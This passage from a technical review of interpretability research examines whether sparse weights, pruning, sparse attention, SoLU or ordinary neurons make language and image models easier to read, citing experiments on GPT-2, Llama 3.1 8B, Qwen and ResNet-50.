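A test of the whole model avoids this limitation. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 68% fewer than before. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss was 3.90. They then fine-tuned the nonzero weights, keeping the rest at zero, and the loss fell to 3.44. They also trained a model of the same size with sparse weights from the start, using a method based on Gao and colleagues', and its loss was 3.45.

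The fitting and fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens, against 2.9 billion for the sparse model. Someone who already has a dense model would therefore need much less data, but the 20.6 million excludes the text used to train GPT-2. The sparse model was also only partway through its training. About a third of its weights were still nonzero, compared with as few as one in 1,000 in the models where Gao and colleagues traced circuits by hand.

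The sparse model and the rewritten GPT-2 had circuits of similar size for choosing a later year and choosing a pronoun. On the other two tasks, removing the selected units hurt the rewritten GPT-2's performance but barely affected the sparse model's. However, the search in the sparse model could select only MLP units, and the Mary and John task depends heavily on attention heads. The sparse model's failure may therefore be due more to the search than to sparse training.

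Fine-tuning trains the factors to predict text well and no longer requires them to reproduce GPT-2's original matrices. The result is a new sparse model that started from GPT-2, so its circuits may not be the ones GPT-2 uses.

### Can people read the sparse units?

Yan and colleagues offer much less evidence about meaning than about size. They took six units that matter for choosing a later year and collected the passages that activated each one most, from a sample of only 2,048 tokens. A language model then suggested a label for each unit. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. The other two concerned punctuation and species names. Many of the published passages are about lobsters, so a label such as "species name" may reflect the sample as much as the unit. Yan and colleagues don't report an intruder test or a test of whether the labels predict when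 the units are active on new text.

Two experiments show that single units can have specific effects. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", Yan and colleagues used one unit's read direction to make GPT-2 favour "down" over "left" a little more. This disturbed unrelated prompts less than a small fine-tuned adjustment did. In an attention head, removing one query unit sent most of the attention to the first token. Such experiments help find where a model does something, but they can be done without knowing what the unit means.

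Another set of sparse factors might fit equally well and give different units. Zheng and colleagues' conditions for a unique factorisation don't cover this case, because the product is only approximate and nobody knows the pattern of zeros beforehand. Yan and colleagues say the units can depend on the text used to fit them, the starting values and the number of connections allowed. They describe the resulting circuits as explanations specific to a task and procedure.

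## Does a network need imposed sparsity to be readable?

The methods in the last few sections all force something to be sparse, such as the weights of a new model or the components of an existing one. But in several earlier experiments, researchers made part of a network sparse and it became little or no easier to read. In 2026, several groups also reported that the neurons of ordinary language models are more readable than most people in the field had thought.

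### Pruned image networks

Removing unneeded weights might make a network easier to read by clearing away clutter, or harder to read by squeezing more concepts into each unit. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on ResNet-50, a standard image network, by counting how many of its units responded to something people have a word for.

The method, called network dissection, uses images in which people have labelled the pixels belonging to each object, texture or colour. It marks the pixels where a unit is unusually active and compares them with the pixels labelled for a concept. The unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two cover. This threshold is low. A unit that marks 100 pixels, only 40 of them on a 300-pixel dog, would still pass with a score of 40/360, or 11%.

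Frankle and Bau pruned a network in rounds. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left, but the network was as accurate as before and had about the same number of interpretable units. Accuracy and the number of interpretable units began to fall only with further pruning. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept.

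The test was run on one unit at a time, so it covers only the first of the three checks. It could not have detected whether a unit's inputs were easier to trace, which is where sparse weights should help most.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* looked at connections and circuits too, in transformer image models. Removing 70% of the weights doubled a measure of how cleanly the connections split into separate groups, and removing 90% nearly quadrupled it. In the dense model, the circuits for individual classes, such as "American alligator", took up about 15% of the nodes. But removing weights didn't make these circuits smaller, and they overlapped at least as much as before.

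The circuits did seem to contain what each class depends on. After pruning without retraining, restoring the weights lost from a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere did much less. Giving a dense model the same extra training without pruning changed the measures for neurons and sparse autoencoder features about as much as pruning did. Without this control, the effects of extra training could be mistaken for effects of pruning.

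Gao and colleagues used different methods and got different results. They removed up to 99.9% of the weights during training and found that circuits shrank when they made the model wider. Pruning an image network gives it no extra neurons to spread its concepts over, which may explain the difference, though the models were also trained to do different things.

### Sparse attention

If a text classifier gives attention to only three words, its decision may depend on those three. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea. Softmax, the usual way of turning scores into shares of attention, never gives a share of exactly zero. An alternative, sparsemax, gives the set of shares closest to the raw scores, which often includes zeros. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

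But attention usually operates on a network's internal values, which already mix information from several words. In "a film nobody could enjoy", a classifier might attend only to the position of "film", but earlier steps may have copied information about "nobody" there.

Meister and colleagues measured this mixing on two sentiment tasks and one topic task. They estimated how strongly each input word affected the values at each position, then scored how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 if it all came from one word to 1 if every word contributed equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention lowered them only slightly or not at all. On film reviews, the sparser they made the attention, the less it agreed with other estimates of which words mattered.

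They also write that the words' influence on the final answer became more evenly spread as attention got sparser. But they report negative correlations between spread and sparsity, which would mean the reverse, so this part of the evidence is hard to use.

A later paper on sparse attention, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tested which heads and links a model needs for a task, and found that after sparse training it needed only a small number of each. The values passed along those links may still mix information from several words, and the paper warns against treating such circuits as complete explanations.

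### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons more readable by changing the nonlinear step in a language model's MLP layers. Their replacement multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The neurons in a layer therefore compete. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This weakens a concept spread over many neurons much more than a concept with its own neuron.

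Used alone, this change made models perform only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored the lost performance. Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each of five models with both changes and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

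In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons examined from each model, this smaller increase is a difference of five neurons, which could easily be chance.

The LayerNorm may also undo part of the change. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and rescales, giving (1, 1, −1, −1), the same output as for an original list of (4, 4, 0, 0). Elhage and colleagues judged the activations before this step, so a concept could look suppressed and still reach the next layer at full strength. They suspect that some superposition survives this way. They later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

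Korznikov and colleagues prevented this by setting all but eight neurons in a layer to exactly zero, which leaves no faint activations to amplify. They made the layers wider to compensate, but this works only up to a point. The share of neurons that were never active rose from 3.5% when the MLP layers were 32 times as wide as the residual stream to 22.9% when they were 64 times as wide.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

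Ordinary networks may already be sparser than they look, which could be why imposing sparsity sometimes adds little. In the peer-reviewed paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Their task was matching a verb to its subject, which Marks and colleagues had used to show that circuits are much smaller when built from sparse autoencoder features than from neurons. After making two changes to the earlier approach, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed.

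The first concerns which numbers in an MLP layer to count as units. The layer calculates its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by an output matrix to get the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had counted these outputs as the units. But a single active neuron can change all the outputs, so its effect appears spread across thousands of units. The outputs are also an arbitrary choice of units because the next layer could undo any mixing of them, whereas the nonlinear step acts on each activation separately. Counting activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

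The second change is a better estimate of how much each neuron matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another and averages the slopes along the way. This takes many passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs one pass. It fixes the attention shares, the normalisation and part of each nonlinear step at their values for the sentence being studied, so the remaining calculation consists almost entirely of addition and multiplication by constants.

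Llama's nonlinear step shows why this helps. It multiplies x by s(x), where s rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = −1.28, the output is −0.28, but the slope is zero because the curve is at its lowest point. A method based on that slope would assign zero importance to everything feeding this neuron. RelP holds s(x) constant at its current value, 0.22, and multiplying x by that constant accounts for the whole output.

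Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, then tested them in the original model on held-out sentences. The model kept nearly all its preference for the right verb form when they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with averages, but lost nearly all of it when they replaced those of the chosen 200 instead.

The comparison used one existing set of sparse autoencoders, and others might do better. But neurons are the model's own parts, so a circuit built from them has no unexplained reconstruction errors, an advantage no second network can match.

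### How many neurons does a prediction need?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went beyond the narrow task of choosing between "is" and "are" and tested a model on ordinary text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few blocks of neurons, called experts, in each layer. Those experts have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 most active and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average.

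In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which summarises tests on 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that these numbers come from one model and leave out a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

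inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons other models need to stay within the same 2.9%. As dense models got larger, the share fell, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
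| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone who wants to read a model, the number of neurons matters more than the share. The counts in the table cover everything a model does to predict the next token, while Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons cover one choice between two verb forms. Someone studying a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons than the table suggests.

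In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses repeatedly. They estimated which neurons mattered on each of 10 million prompts, linked neurons that mattered together unusually often, and split the linked neurons into groups of at most 128. On new prompts, a group had to pass two main tests in some set of layers. Removing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact.

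One group of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers they span, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without them, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". On most prompts ending in "an", these six neurons, together with four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, were enough to preserve the prediction.

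On prompts where the group passed both tests, removing any one of its six neurons had almost no effect, because the others compensated. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

Groups like these explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. They explained 12 or more of the model's 32 layers on 3.3% of prompts. The most common kind, as classified by a language model, completes stock phrases, and fewer than 4% of the groups retrieve or calculate something. The search found no such group for about nine prompts in ten, but it examined only the last token of each prompt and may have missed many groups, so 10.3% isn't an upper limit.

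### Do neurons have one job?

A small set of neurons is useful only if people can tell what the neurons do. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that they usually can. A neuron in a modern language model can activate positively or negatively, and the essay counts each direction, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

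The essay also disputes a classic piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image network, where a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog-detecting neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

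InceptionV1's last layer offers stronger evidence. Almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them became so when the network was retrained with newer architectural features and the same size and data. If so, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was hard to interpret, because the retrained network had no more of them. This doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, since small networks trained on artificial data clearly learn it.

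The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay treats this as one job that expanded to related phrases, but the label "detects iy" would be wrong on some inputs. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that decisions about how to count such neurons change the percentage, and that readers should take it as a rough guide. inneratom-ai plans to test the figure but has not published results.

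Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested neuron descriptions more objectively. Given only a description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random. Most random text has nothing to do with Colorado, so for a neuron described as responding to Colorado, text about neighbouring states would be a harder test.

A second result is more convincing. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The result covers only strong activations, and some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

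Even a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may have a consistent effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". In the paper's sample, neurons promoted two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases. A neuron could still promote different concepts on different occasions, so this result doesn't show that each neuron promotes only one concept.

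Arora and colleagues used existing descriptions of neurons to explain how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any of the groups except "state" altered the top answer. So the labels have some predictive value, although the groups leave out more than 200 of the selected neurons.

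Nearly all these tests use ordinary text. In another forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test data matters. A description that works on typical web pages might fail on the rare inputs where a model misbehaves.

The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert's neurons receive only the tokens sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token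 itself.

### Few neurons, but many connections

No one has shown that the neurons that matter in a dense model have few connections between them. In a separate test of connections, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. They had to keep about 100,000 connections, or roughly 100 per neuron, to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

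Keeping only a few neurons doesn't solve this problem, and neither did keeping only a few features. Two layers of 320 neurons each still have 102,400 possible direct connections between them, and some of these may be interference. Short rules also explained far fewer individual weights in dense models than in sparse ones.

A named group of neurons also doesn't necessarily carry out a calculation in steps. The six neurons for "an" seem mostly to add to the same effect, each pushing towards the same kind of word. Shilov and colleagues say that some of their groups may pass results from one neuron to the next, while others may just repeat the same signal in several layers. Their tests don't yet distinguish the two.

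Dense language models already have some of what imposed sparsity is meant to provide. On a given input, a minority of their neurons accounts for most of the effect on the output, and people can describe many of those neurons when they are strongly active. But the circuits with few enough connections to trace by hand, such as the nine-edge circuit that closes a string, came from models trained with nearly all their weights at zero.

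Some of the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense circuits may come from Gao and colleagues' decision to include channels of the residual stream in their circuits. In a dense model, one neuron can write to all of these channels, as it can to the MLP outputs that Arora and colleagues stopped counting. Connecting neurons directly to one another would be fairer to the dense model, but Arora and colleagues did that and still needed about 100,000 edges.
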